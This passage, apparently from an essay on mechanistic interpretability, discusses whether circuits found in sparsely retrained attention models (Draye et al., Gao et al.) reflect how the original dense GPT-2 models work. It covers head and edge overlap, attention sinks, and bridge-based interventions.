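*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the main limitation of attention-sparse training. Fine-tuning takes time, and the circuit found afterward is the retrained model's. The original may do the same task differently. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the sparse model itself, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the original works.

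Draye and colleagues accept this, writing that preserving the original circuit is not their goal and that they expect training to reorganise the computation. When they ranked GPT-2's heads by importance on two tasks, 40 to 50 per cent of the top heads were the same before and after retraining. Single edges overlapped much less. They compared each sparse head's active edges with the same number of highest-weighted edges in the corresponding dense head, and only 5 to 10 per cent matched, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads paired at random.

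The edges that survive sparsity training are mostly not the ones with the most attention in the original model, so top-k and learned sparsity would select different edges for the same text. Attention sinks may explain part of the difference, because edges to the first token rank at the top in a dense head and the gated model has largely dropped them. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how much the two methods still differ on edges that carry content.

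Similar losses don't show that a simplified model explains the original, either. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the internal states of small transformers. The simplified versions matched the originals well on text like the training data, but less well on text that required the model to generalise, where either version could succeed when the other failed. The study didn't cover retrained attention, but the gated models could have the same problem, because training held their loss steady only on ordinary text.

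Some evidence suggests that studying a sparse model can help explain dense ones. The sparse model's bracket circuit averages over the whole context, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model directly to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors at every layer. They trained the pair to predict well even when part of the computation ran in one model and part in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with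 a single quotation mark. Changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon also had an effect in the right direction, but a weaker one. They call these results preliminary.

A similar test is possible with the gated models without a bridge, because each of their heads started as a particular head in the original. Researchers could cut or patch the five edges from "large" to the last position in the original GPT-2, using the same heads and positions. If the answer "small" became less likely, that would suggest the original also uses those edges. If nothing changed, the original might have a backup route, or retraining might have created the one in the gated model. Draye and colleagues compared which heads and edges matter in the two models, but they don't report applying an intervention from one to the other.
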